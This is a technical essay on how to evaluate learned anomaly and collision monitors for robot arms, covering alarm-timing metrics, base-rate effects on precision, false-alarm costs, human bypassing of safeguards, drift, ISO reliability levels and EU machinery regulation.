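When a benchmark scores complete runs, an alarm in the last second counts as much as one in the first. A simple remedy is to give the detector only the beginning of each run.

*Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* compared six detectors on a simulated robot arm that fed people, moved their arms, bathed them in bed and scratched an itch. The comparison used the first 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum episode length.

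The largest jump came in bed bathing, where one detector's AUROC rose from 0.71 at 75% of the maximum episode length to 1.00 at full length. Its anomaly score was the disagreement among five networks trained to predict the robot's next state. According to the study, anomalous episodes ran to the maximum length, while most normal ones lasted at most 50–75% as long. The perfect score may therefore reflect episode length more than anything the robot did wrong.

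Which detector scored best also depended on the cut-off. On the itch-scratching task, the detector Tran-AD had the highest AUROC (0.77) at 10% of the maximum length, but at full length it ranked second to last at 0.83, while the best detector scored 0.93.

These results show how much a detector depends on late information, but they don't measure its detection delay, because the cut-offs aren't tied to when each anomaly began.

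### Scoring the delay

Several robot benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 score the timing of alarms, but they define good timing differently. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which introduced FIPER, uses timestep-wise accuracy. An alarm at step t of a failed rollout with a maximum length of T steps earns 1 − t/T, so earlier alarms always score higher. The balanced version averages this credit over all failed rollouts, then takes the mean of that average and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm.

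This scoring rule does penalise late alarms, and Li and colleagues' clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on it. However, the rule measures delay from the start of the rollout rather than from the failure. If a robot drops an object at step 80 of 100, a correct alarm at step 81 scores 0.19, while a baseless alarm at step 5 scores 0.95.

Other benchmarks compare the alarm with a labelled moment. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection as early if it comes no later than the failure. Park and colleagues' *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports how far the alarm precedes or follows the failure, as a fraction of the rollout's length. *PREFAIL* (2026), which covers lifting and placing objects, counts an alarm as correct only if it leaves time to prevent the failure. Its timeliness ratio divides the time of the alarm by the last moment when stepping in would help, so the ideal value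 is 1.

Suppose a rollout lasts 100 steps, the robot fails at step 60, and step 50 is the last chance to prevent the failure. The table shows how each rule would score alarms at four times.

| Scoring rule | Step 10 | Step 45 | Step 58 | Step 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm in the rollout | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Timestep-wise accuracy | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Early | Early | Early | Late |
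| Park and colleagues | 0.50 early | 0.15 early | 0.02 early | 0.30 late |
| *PREFAIL* | 0.20 | 0.90 | Too late | Too late |

The alarm at step 10 scores highest on timestep-wise accuracy but has the lower timeliness ratio of the two alarms that *PREFAIL* accepts. The goal in *PREFAIL* is for the robot to complete as much of the task as possible before an intervention. A monitor that protects people should not aim for the last possible moment, because any error in estimating that moment could injure someone.

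Each measure can also mislead when reported alone. *PREFAIL* counts late alarms as false positives instead of missed failures. If a monitor catches five failures in time and five too late, its recall, or true positive rate, is 100% by the usual formula, and the late alarms lower only its precision, to 50%. Park and colleagues average the timing over detected failures only, so missing failures that would have been caught late can improve a monitor's average. Early and late alarms can also cancel out in that average.

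Even so, these measures show delays that don't appear in whole-run scores. Park and colleagues found that a version of SAFE raised its alarms late on average in three of four settings. In the worst setting, OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks, the average alarm came 27% of the rollout's length after the failure.

The time available to detect a failure also differs between simulation and reality. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data, three common failure types occurred on average 9 to 16 seconds into simulated rollouts, but only 4 to 5 seconds into rollouts on the real robot. A monitor that needs several seconds of observations before its score becomes reliable could therefore detect a failure in advance in simulation but too late on the robot.

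Li and colleagues recommend measuring warning time from when the alarm arrives, after all processing, and reporting false alarms alongside it. To protect a person, the alarm must also leave enough time for the arm to stop.

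## What alarms are worth when faults are rare

A timely alarm is of little use if nearly all alarms are false and the operator has stopped checking them. The proportion of alarms that are false depends on how common faults are (the base rate), and benchmark designers choose the share of faulty runs for their own convenience.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty runs and has a false positive rate of 5%. Both figures are assumptions, and rather generous ones. If the scores of normal and faulty runs followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would have an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than *FactoryNet*'s 0.948 on voraus-AD. With a base rate b,

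precision = b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On voraus-AD's test set, which has 755 faulty runs and 419 normal ones, the detector would raise about 680 correct alarms and 21 false ones, a precision of 97%.

Now assume that one run in 10,000 contains a fault. At 11 seconds a run, 10,000 runs take about 31 hours of continuous work. In that time the detector raises 500 false alarms and has a 90% chance of catching the fault, so its precision is about 0.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

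| Runs with a fault | Precision | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 755 of 1,174 (voraus-AD test set) | 97% | 6 |
| 1 in 40 | 32% | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 16 |

The rate of one in 40 comes from a real production line. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables in electric motors for just over five hours. The paper's anomaly rates add up to about eight in 324 operations, including missing cables, failed insertions and a jammed solder feeder. This was a new system on its first long run, so an established line should have fewer faults. Situations that endanger people are presumably much rarer than missing cables.

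### In defence of AUROC

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row of the table, and some researchers consider this a serious defect of the metric. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. Average precision summarises the precision over all thresholds. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues for such measures when one class is rare.

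Others reply that AUROC is useful because it ignores the base rate. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend it with simulations and a case study from biology. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the class balance, and disputes the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better for rare cases.

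The reply is a good one for robot benchmarks. A random detector's average precision equals the share of anomalies in the data, so it would be 0.64 on voraus-AD's test set and 0.0001 in the assumed factory. Average precision on the benchmark would therefore overstate a detector's performance in the factory far more than AUROC does. Like AUROC, true and false positive rates don't depend on the base rate, so an engineer can take them from a benchmark and combine them with a particular site's base rate, as in the table. This works only if the site's faults and normal runs resemble those in the benchmark.

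AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, but the engineer needs the detection rate at a very low one. If one run in 10,000 has a fault and a detector catches 90% of faults, at least half of its alarms will be correct only if it raises a false alarm on at most about one normal run in 11,000. With 419 normal test runs, the lowest measurable false positive rate above zero is one in 419.

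### What a perfect record would prove

If a detector raised no alarm on any of the 419 normal runs, its true false positive rate p could still be above zero. The probability of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if an event has not occurred in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 419 runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.7%. The robot completes about 327 runs an hour, so that rate would mean about two false alarms an hour.

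The rule is common in drug safety, where researchers apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and also asks how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent question for a detector is how much ordinary variation the normal runs contained. The normal runs in voraus-AD, for example, include no cold starts.

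Under the rule, a test without false alarms must last three times as long as the interval between false alarms that it is meant to show. A detector has to run for 24 hours without a false alarm to show that it raises fewer than one per eight-hour shift. Confirming a rate of one in 11,000 runs takes about 33,000 runs without a false alarm, or roughly 100 hours. voraus-AD contains six and a half hours of recordings in total, including the training data and the faults. If false alarms come in clusters, for example on cold mornings, 24 hours without one on a single day are much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

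### Lost production and ignored alarms

A false stop wastes at least the time needed to restart. On Kim and colleagues' line, an operator takes an average of 4 seconds to deal with a lighting fault, 16 seconds to replace a missing cable and 310 seconds to repair the solder feeder. If each false alarm in the assumed factory wasted 16 seconds, 16 alarms an hour would take up about 7% of the working time.

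That assumes somebody is standing next to the robot. In Kim and colleagues' factory, an operator came every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload parts and did other work in between. If the pick-and-place robot were visited on the same schedule and waited after each alarm for the next visit, it would run only about a quarter of the time. The factory would then have to pay for a full-time attendant or turn the detector off.

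Kim and colleagues also measured how much slowing and stopping for people delays production. Their robot has no fence. A laser scanner records the surroundings, and a neural network estimates which parts of the space are occupied. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed if something enters an outer zone and stops if something enters the inner one. The team recorded the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data under different rules. The learned monitor increased production time by 9%, while a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 20 cm of the table increased it by 23%.

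Many of those stops were for people who were close, so the percentages include time lost to necessary protection. The difference between them suggests that a better monitor can avoid a lot of lost time, although the replay doesn't show whether the learned monitor protects people as well as the simple rule. Kim and colleagues describe the learned monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

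Frequent false alarms also change what operators do. At one fault in 10,000 runs, the operator gets about 555 false alarms for every correct one. An operator who has checked the first hundred and found nothing will be tempted to press restart without looking. If they do, a correct alarm only delays the fault by a few seconds.

### Bypassed safeguards

People also disable protection that gets in their way, for instance by putting a spare actuator into a door switch so the machine runs with its door open. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* presents a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. The respondents estimated that safeguards are bypassed on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also affects people who don't know about it.

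Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%) as an occasion for bypassing. About a quarter knew of an accident that a bypass had caused in a company they worked for or supervised, and a further 27% knew of a near accident. Where managers tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere, and twice as many respondents reported an accident. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news report on the survey, reports about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

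These are estimates by people whom DGUV recruited at trade fairs, in journals and through advertisements, and nobody inspected the machines. An earlier study, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues' *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), combined estimates from about 1,000 experts with an examination of some 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts put the share of affected machines at 37% or more. Bypassing may have become less common since then, as 57% of the later respondents believed, but the two surveys are too different to measure a trend.

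Neither survey covers learned detectors, but they show why people might soon switch off one that stops a robot every four minutes. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that people most often bypass safeguards because the safety concept makes the machine hard to operate, clean or repair. Among respondents, 45% thought that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, but only 15% thought so of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less.

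The survey also supports the case for learned monitors. When asked what would prevent bypassing, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery. A monitor that causes fewer unnecessary stops than the device it replaces, as in Kim and colleagues' replay, would give workers less reason to bypass it.

### When normal operation changes

A false positive rate measured during installation may not last, because joints wear, temperatures change, and factories switch to new products. Engineers call the resulting changes in the data "drift".

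*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of an anomaly detector on a robot whose platform hangs from four motor-driven cables. The detector learns the pattern of motor torques while the platform hangs still, then raises an alarm if the torques move too far from it. The team created anomalies by blowing air at the platform with a fan. They ran 14 tests, most lasting 12 hours.

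The detector caught every gust, but on average only 54% of the calm time passed without an alarm, even though the motors were warm before each test and the laboratory stayed at about 20 °C. Garrido and colleagues suspect that small changes in temperature or humidity, or effects inside the motors, caused the false alarms. In one ten-hour test, only 0.2% of the calm time was free of alarms. A detector whose alarm is on almost constantly will catch every gust, so its perfect detection rate in that test is not evidence that it can recognize gusts.

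They then let the detector update itself. When the average distance from the learned pattern over one second is between 75% and 100% of the threshold, the detector relearns the pattern from the latest data it has classified as normal. With these updates, the detector still caught every gust, and 95% of the calm time passed without an alarm. The remaining 5% amounts to almost three minutes of false alarm per hour of calm.

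Automatic updates work well when drift is harmless and faults are sudden. But a gearbox that is wearing out also changes the torques slowly, and the detector might accept each small change as normal. Garrido and colleagues tested only gusts, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

Software updates and replacement robots can change the data abruptly. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) describes a smart factory in which a steadily rising rate of detected anomalies triggers new data collection and an adjustment of the model. This trigger has a weakness, because the rate also rises when a machine is developing more faults. According to *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), a study of ship motors, the most common approach in practice is to retrain the model at regular intervals. Between retrainings,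 drift can cause false alarms or delay the detection of a fault.

Recalibration takes new data and testing as well as computing time. A factory would need nearly three hours of normal runs to train MVT-Flow on a new task, and another 24 hours without a false alarm to show again that false alarms occur less than once a shift. The robot can keep working in the meantime, but nobody yet knows how reliable its monitor is. Checking that the new version still catches faults would mean staging them again, which most factories would probably skip.

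### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Precision counts every correct alarm equally, however serious the harm it prevents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures based on what happens after the monitor acts. The measures were developed for monitors that check perception systems, such as a car's pedestrian detector, but the idea also applies to robot arms.

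Each test situation gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how much useful work the machine does. The evaluator calculates both scores with the monitor (S₁, M₁) and without it (S₀, M₀), as well as the safety score S* that the system would achieve if its perception made no errors. Averaged over n situations,

safety gain = (1/n) Σ (S₁ − S₀)

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ (S* − S₁)

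availability cost = (1/n) Σ (M₀ − M₁).

The safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the danger that remains. They add up to the danger without a monitor. The availability cost is the work lost because of the monitor.

In the simplest case, every missed hazard costs one unit of safety and every false alarm costs one unit of work. The measures then reduce to familiar rates multiplied by the base rate b, here the share of runs with a hazard:

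safety gain = b · TPR

residual hazard = b · (1 − TPR)

availability cost = (1 − b) · FPR.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose a robot arm works beside people, and 10 of its 10,000 runs would injure someone if nothing stopped them. Detector A scores eight of the ten dangerous runs higher than any normal run and scores the other two like random normal runs. Detector B scores all ten dangerous runs higher than 80% of the normal runs but cannot distinguish them from the remaining 20%. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

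Assume too that every alarm comes in time, and that a false alarm costs one run.

| Detector and threshold | Dangerous runs stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no false alarms | 8 of 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| B, false alarms on 1% of normal runs | 0.5 of 10 on average | 0.00005 | 0.00095 | 0.01 |
| B, false alarms on 20% of normal runs | 10 of 10 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.20 |

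Detector A prevents eight injuries without stopping any normal runs. Detector B can prevent all ten, but only by stopping about 2,000 normal runs, or 1,000 for each additional injury prevented. At a threshold with few false alarms, B is almost useless. The factory's managers can use these measures to discuss whether preventing two more injuries justifies 2,000 stops, though the measures don't determine the answer.

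The answer can change if the injuries differ in severity. Suppose eight of the dangerous runs would each cause a light bump, with a harm of 0.01, and two would each cause a hard blow, with a harm of 1. If A misses the two hard blows, it still stops eight of the ten dangerous runs but removes only 4% of the harm. Its AUROC stays at 0.9. A late alarm would reduce the safety gain as much as a missed one, since the person has already been hit.

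### Counting accidents instead of errors

Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to score the same monitor in two ways. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a self-driving car, and the team disturbed the camera images with smoke, sun flare, noise and other effects in 53 simulations. The monitor made the car brake when the images or the detections looked implausible.

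The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065 when it was scored on whether it caught the pedestrian detector's errors. When it was scored on accidents and driving time, the figures were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800, meaning that it prevented only half the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percentage points. The availability costs differ largely because the car stays stopped after an alarm, so one false alarm early in the journey ends it. A robot that waits for an operator after each alarm has the same problem.

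A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another of their examples, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and if its monitor rejects a good site, the drone may have only worse ones left. Stopping a robot arm is usually safer than letting it continue, but perhaps not if the arm is supporting a patient's weight or has trapped someone's hand against a table.

### Monitors for landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data, and it made an error on 20% of the images.

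Three monitors could reject an image. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third checked whether the values inside the network resembled those of correct detections.

The last column of the table gives the safety gain that would result from rejecting the same number of images at random.

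| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors. They also rejected 39% of the images the network handled correctly, or about 30% of all images.

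Random rejection would have achieved most of the combined safety gain. The first two monitors do little better than chance here, which isn't surprising because they check for unsuitable conditions rather than errors, and the network often still works in such conditions. The third does almost twice as well as chance.

The team also tested the second and third monitors on artificially degraded images. With moderate blur, the image-property monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every image, including the 58% that the network would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues argue that frequent rejections are acceptable in such rare conditions, but they consider the availability in their main test too low for safety-critical use.

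The base rate in that test was also unusually favourable to the monitors, because the network failed on one image in five. If a better network failed on one image in 1,000 and the monitors' detection and false positive rates stayed the same, they would reject about 800 good images for every error they caught.

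## What safety standards and accident records ask for

A detector with few false alarms is usable, but a protective function must also work when someone is in danger, and standards and laws specify how reliably and how quickly. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. This definition covers an emergency stop and a detector that people rely on to stop a robot arm before it hits them, but not a detector that only picks out damaged cans.

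### How reliable a stop has to be

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. The old edition required the same reliability for all of a robot's safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, the new edition gives almost every conceivable function its own default reliability level. Designers may choose a different level if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

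The levels come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It rates functions from level a to level e, and each level has a limit on dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people without the function's protection. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to give the failure-free hours needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets its limit.

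| Function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c | Fewer than 3 | 1 million |
| Protective stop, triggered by a protective device | d | Fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | d | Fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| Functions of robots too weak to be a significant hazard | Usually b | Fewer than 10 | 300,000 |

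Level d is the natural comparison for a learned monitor because the monitor would trigger a protective stop. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, a page by the robot controls maker KEBA, mentions an alternative target under a related standard of fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours.

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to every robot in the datasets. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots in places open to the public, so a robot that feeds patients would fall outside it. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and also expresses reliability in performance levels.

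### Where the hourly figure comes from

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a stop circuit rather than measuring it by running the circuit for three million hours before sale. The calculation uses the failure rates of the parts, the way the parts are connected, and the share of its own faults that the system detects.

Suppose a circuit has two channels, and either can stop the robot. Each channel fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, a rate λ of about 1.14 failures per million hours. The system tests both channels every 24 hours and keeps the robot stopped if it finds a fault, so people lose protection only if both channels fail between two tests. If the failures are independent, this happens at a rate of about

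λ² · T = (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour,

where T is the time between tests. In practice, overheating or a power surge can destroy both channels at once. If 2% of failures have such a shared cause, they alone add 0.02 · λ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is hundreds of times more than the independent failures, but still well within level d.

This calculation covers parts that break. A learned detector can miss a person while all its parts work, and a second copy wouldn't help, because both copies would give the same recording the same score. In the example's terms, the share of failures with a common cause would be 100%. Two differently designed detectors would share fewer misses, but an engineer can't assume that their misses are independent, because both may have trouble detecting, for example, a hand in a grey glove in front of a grey table.

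ISO 13849-1 deals with design errors and software bugs separately, through rules for how engineers specify, write and test a program. These rules suit software whose correct behaviour has been specified in advance, but nobody can write down every pattern of torques or pixels that should trigger a learned detector. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that traditional safety assurance needs most of the safety knowledge beforehand.

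ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, sorts AI technology into three classes. For the first class, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. For the second, engineers can make up for the gaps with additional methods, and for the third, no known methods are adequate. A deep network that monitors a robot would probably not belong in the first class.

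### Misses per collision and failures per hour

Brockmann and colleagues recorded 142 staged collisions between an arm and its surroundings, the largest such set in the datasets for industrial robots. Even if a detector caught every one, the rule of three would show only that its miss rate is below about 2.1%, or roughly one in 50 collisions of this type, which is far from what level d requires. MVT-Flow falls well short of catching them all.

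A miss rate counts failures per collision, while the standards count them per hour. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how often the monitor has to act. Suppose that once every eight hours, somebody gets in the arm's way and only the monitor can prevent an injury. With a miss rate of 2.1%, the monitor would fail

0.021 / 8 ≈ 0.0026 times per hour,

or about once every 380 hours. That is some 2,600 times the limit for level d. To meet the limit, the monitor could miss at most eight in a million of these situations, and a test would need 375,000 collisions without a miss to show it.

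A rig that staged one collision in every 11-second run could produce 375,000 collisions in about seven weeks. The number of collisions is therefore less of an obstacle than their variety. If they all involved the same foam block, the test would show only that the detector reliably recognises collisions with that block.

The comparison with the standards is rough because a detector that misses one person may catch the next, while a broken stop circuit protects nobody until someone repairs it. But a detector may also miss the same situation every time it occurs, and no self-test will detect this as a fault.

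The alternative is to count hours of ordinary operation. Three million hours would take one robot 342 years, but a fleet of 5,000, about as many as Renault has, would take 25 days. At one dangerous situation every eight hours, the three million hours would contain the same 375,000 tests as before. Robots behind fences would encounter almost no dangerous situations, so their failure-free hours would be little evidence that the monitor works. Somebody would also have to notice every miss, including those where the person stepped away before being hit, and retraining the detector would restart the count.

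### Stopping before contact

How quickly a protective function must respond depends on how far away the person is, so no single response time applies to every function. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance and includes safety functions that limit both.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at speed v_h while the arm moves towards the person at speed v_r. The monitor raises the alarm after a delay T_d, and the arm then brakes steadily for a time T_b. To avoid contact, they must start at least this far apart:

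distance = v_h · (T_d + T_b) + v_r · T_d + ½ · v_r · T_b.

The table is based on a person who keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed machine safety standards commonly assume, until the arm stops. The arm moves at full speed during the delay and averages half that speed while braking. Its assumed deceleration is 2.5 m/s², which stops it from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds and from 0.25 m/s in 0.1 seconds.

| Detection delay | Distance needed, arm at 1 m/s | Arm's own travel | Distance needed, arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm's own travel |
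|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 1.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.36 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.18 s | 1.31 m | 0.38 m | 0.51 m | 0.06 m |
| 1.00 s | 3.44 m | 1.20 m | 2.02 m | 0.26 m |

The longest average delay that Grambow and colleagues measured in their contact tasks was 0.18 seconds. In the timing test by Kang and colleagues, the longest wait for a new window was one second. When a robot moves at 1 m/s, a one-second delay adds 2.6 metres to the required separation distance.

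Both of those detectors use machine data, so they can start to respond only at contact and could not meet any of these distances. The relevant measure for them is how far the arm travels after contact, which is 38 centimetres at 1 m/s with a delay of 0.18 seconds. In a hard impact, the certified force limit would probably act long before the arm had moved that far. A camera or scanner can respond while the person is still approaching, so it might prevent contact.

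Designers also have to use the longest possible delay, not the average. If a monitor usually responds in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes one second, a safe layout for the faster arm has to allow 3.44 metres.

Some collaborative applications permit contact, and the revised ISO 10218 limits its force and pressure. According to IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes contact that pushes a body part away from contact that clamps it, and pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. A designer could not use the collisions in voraus-AD, which all involve light objects, to determine whether a detector keeps contact within these limits.

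### European law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU miscalculated the date as 14 January in the original text and corrected it within days.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Union justifies the stricter treatment on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which might make harm more likely and more severe. The requirement also applies when the component is built into a machine, unless an outside body has already assessed the component separately.

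It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that stops learning before it is installed. The regulation's introduction exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. MVT-Flow doesn't change after training, so a manufacturer could argue that it is exempt. But its behaviour was learned from data rather than programmed. Intertek (2025) argues that training is itself a form of evolution, and that most components based on machine learning will therefore face the stricter requirements. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits from this broad interpretation, but the regulation's wording does allow it.

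A detector that keeps learning, such as the self-updating one that Garrido and colleagues tested on a cable-driven robot, clearly falls under the rule and may have trouble meeting another. The European Union prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including those the machine makes itself while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer using such a detector for protection would have to show that no series of updates could make a dangerous fault count as normal.

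The regulation also requires a protective device to stop the machine, or prevent it from starting, if one of the device's components fails or is missing. A monitor can meet this requirement when a camera is unplugged, but it doesn't register a failure when it fails to recognise a person. For self-evolving systems, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Investigators could then at least reconstruct what the monitor's score was before an accident.

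### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Without this change, a learned safety component would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

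EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, but notes that the effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those developed for the AI Act. The requirements the Commission must carry over include quality criteria for training, validation and test data, but not a minimum AUROC.

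Under the same law, software used only for quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A detector of damaged cans would normally not count, but it might if the cans contained acid.

### How robots injure people at work

A monitor can meet a reliability target while detecting the wrong events, so it matters how robots injure people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national register, and 83% of them involved stationary robots. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot.

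In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and mainly led to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

Both studies rely on short descriptions in official records, so they probably miss some cases. The severe injury reports also exclude bruises and near misses. Neither study measured how many hours people worked near robots, so the counts can't be converted into hourly rates to compare with the standards.

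The table compares what the datasets contain with three situations that machinery safety rules address. The last row adds the equipment faults that most of the datasets contain.

| Situation | In the datasets | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance or troubleshooting inside the cell | Absent from voraus-AD, AURSAD and RoAD | Disconnected power, or a special mode with reduced risk |
| Unexpected start | Absent from voraus-AD, AURSAD and RoAD | Restart only by a deliberate action |
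| Person entering the workspace | A few small sets with actors or volunteers | Fences, door switches, scanners |
| Worn joints, wrong loads, lost objects | Common | Inspection, repair, learned detectors |

A detector trained on production runs is poorly suited to maintenance. A technician moves the arm slowly, in unusual directions and with parts removed, so almost every movement is unlike the training data. The detector would raise alarms constantly, and the technician would switch it off.

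An unexpected start is difficult for a different reason: the arm's signals are normal while it stands still, and the first sign of trouble is the movement itself. By then, a technician's hand may be a few centimetres away. The European Union's regulation requires precautions before the arm moves. Operators must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start.

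A camera could help here by recognising a person inside the cell and blocking the start. It would have to detect people rather than departures from the norm, since a technician may enter the cell every morning as part of normal operation.

Equipment faults can also hurt people, for example when a worn gripper throws a heavy part. The severity depends on the part and on who is nearby, but the labels for a can that the robot lost don't include either.

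### A detector beside the certified functions

Learned monitors look much more useful as an addition to certified functions than as a replacement. An added monitor can request a stop, but it can't cancel or delay one that another function has triggered. It can send the request through an existing input, such as the one for external protective devices on Universal Robots' arms. The certified system carries out the stop, so the monitor doesn't have to control the brakes.

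This arrangement makes an imperfect detector worth having. Suppose that over several years, ten people in a large company would suffer injuries that the certified functions don't prevent. A monitor that detects 60% of the dangerous situations in time would prevent six of these injuries. A monitor that misses 40% would be unacceptable as a worker's only protection, but workers are safer with it than with the certified functions alone.

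The monitor has to detect situations that the other functions miss. If it recognises only hard impacts, which already trip the force limit, it could catch 90% of all collisions without preventing any injuries. The subtle faults in voraus-AD are useful here because they escape the built-in protection. A better test would use dangerous situations that also escape that protection, such as a slow movement that traps a hand against a sharp edge.

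The argument also depends on what people do after they install the monitor. If a factory removes a fence or raises the arm's speed because the monitor is there, the monitor is no longer an addition but performs a safety function, and the standards' default for a protective stop would be level d. Workers may similarly stand closer to an arm that they believe will detect them. The European Union guards against this kind of substitution for emergency stops by requiring that they back up other safeguards and not replace them.

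A monitor may be regulated even if its manufacturer calls it an extra. The amended definition of "safety component" in the European Union's AI Act covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. If a manufacturer advertises a monitor as protection for workers, the monitor may therefore count as a safety component, even if the robot would be acceptably safe without it.

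### What a safety case would contain

A safety case applies to a particular robot at a particular site. Similarly, ISO's revised standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" for robots that share a space with people, because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative.

Hodge and colleagues describe how to derive requirements for a learned component from the hazards of the whole system, then collect evidence that it meets them. For a camera that watches for hands near the can-moving arm, the argument could have these parts:

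1. **The hazard.** The arm could trap a hand against the conveyor. The team states which certified functions already reduce this risk and what they leave uncovered.
2. **The requirement.** At an arm speed of 0.25 m/s, the monitor must raise the alarm within 0.18 seconds when a person comes within 51 centimetres. The team also sets a maximum miss rate and a maximum number of false stops per shift.
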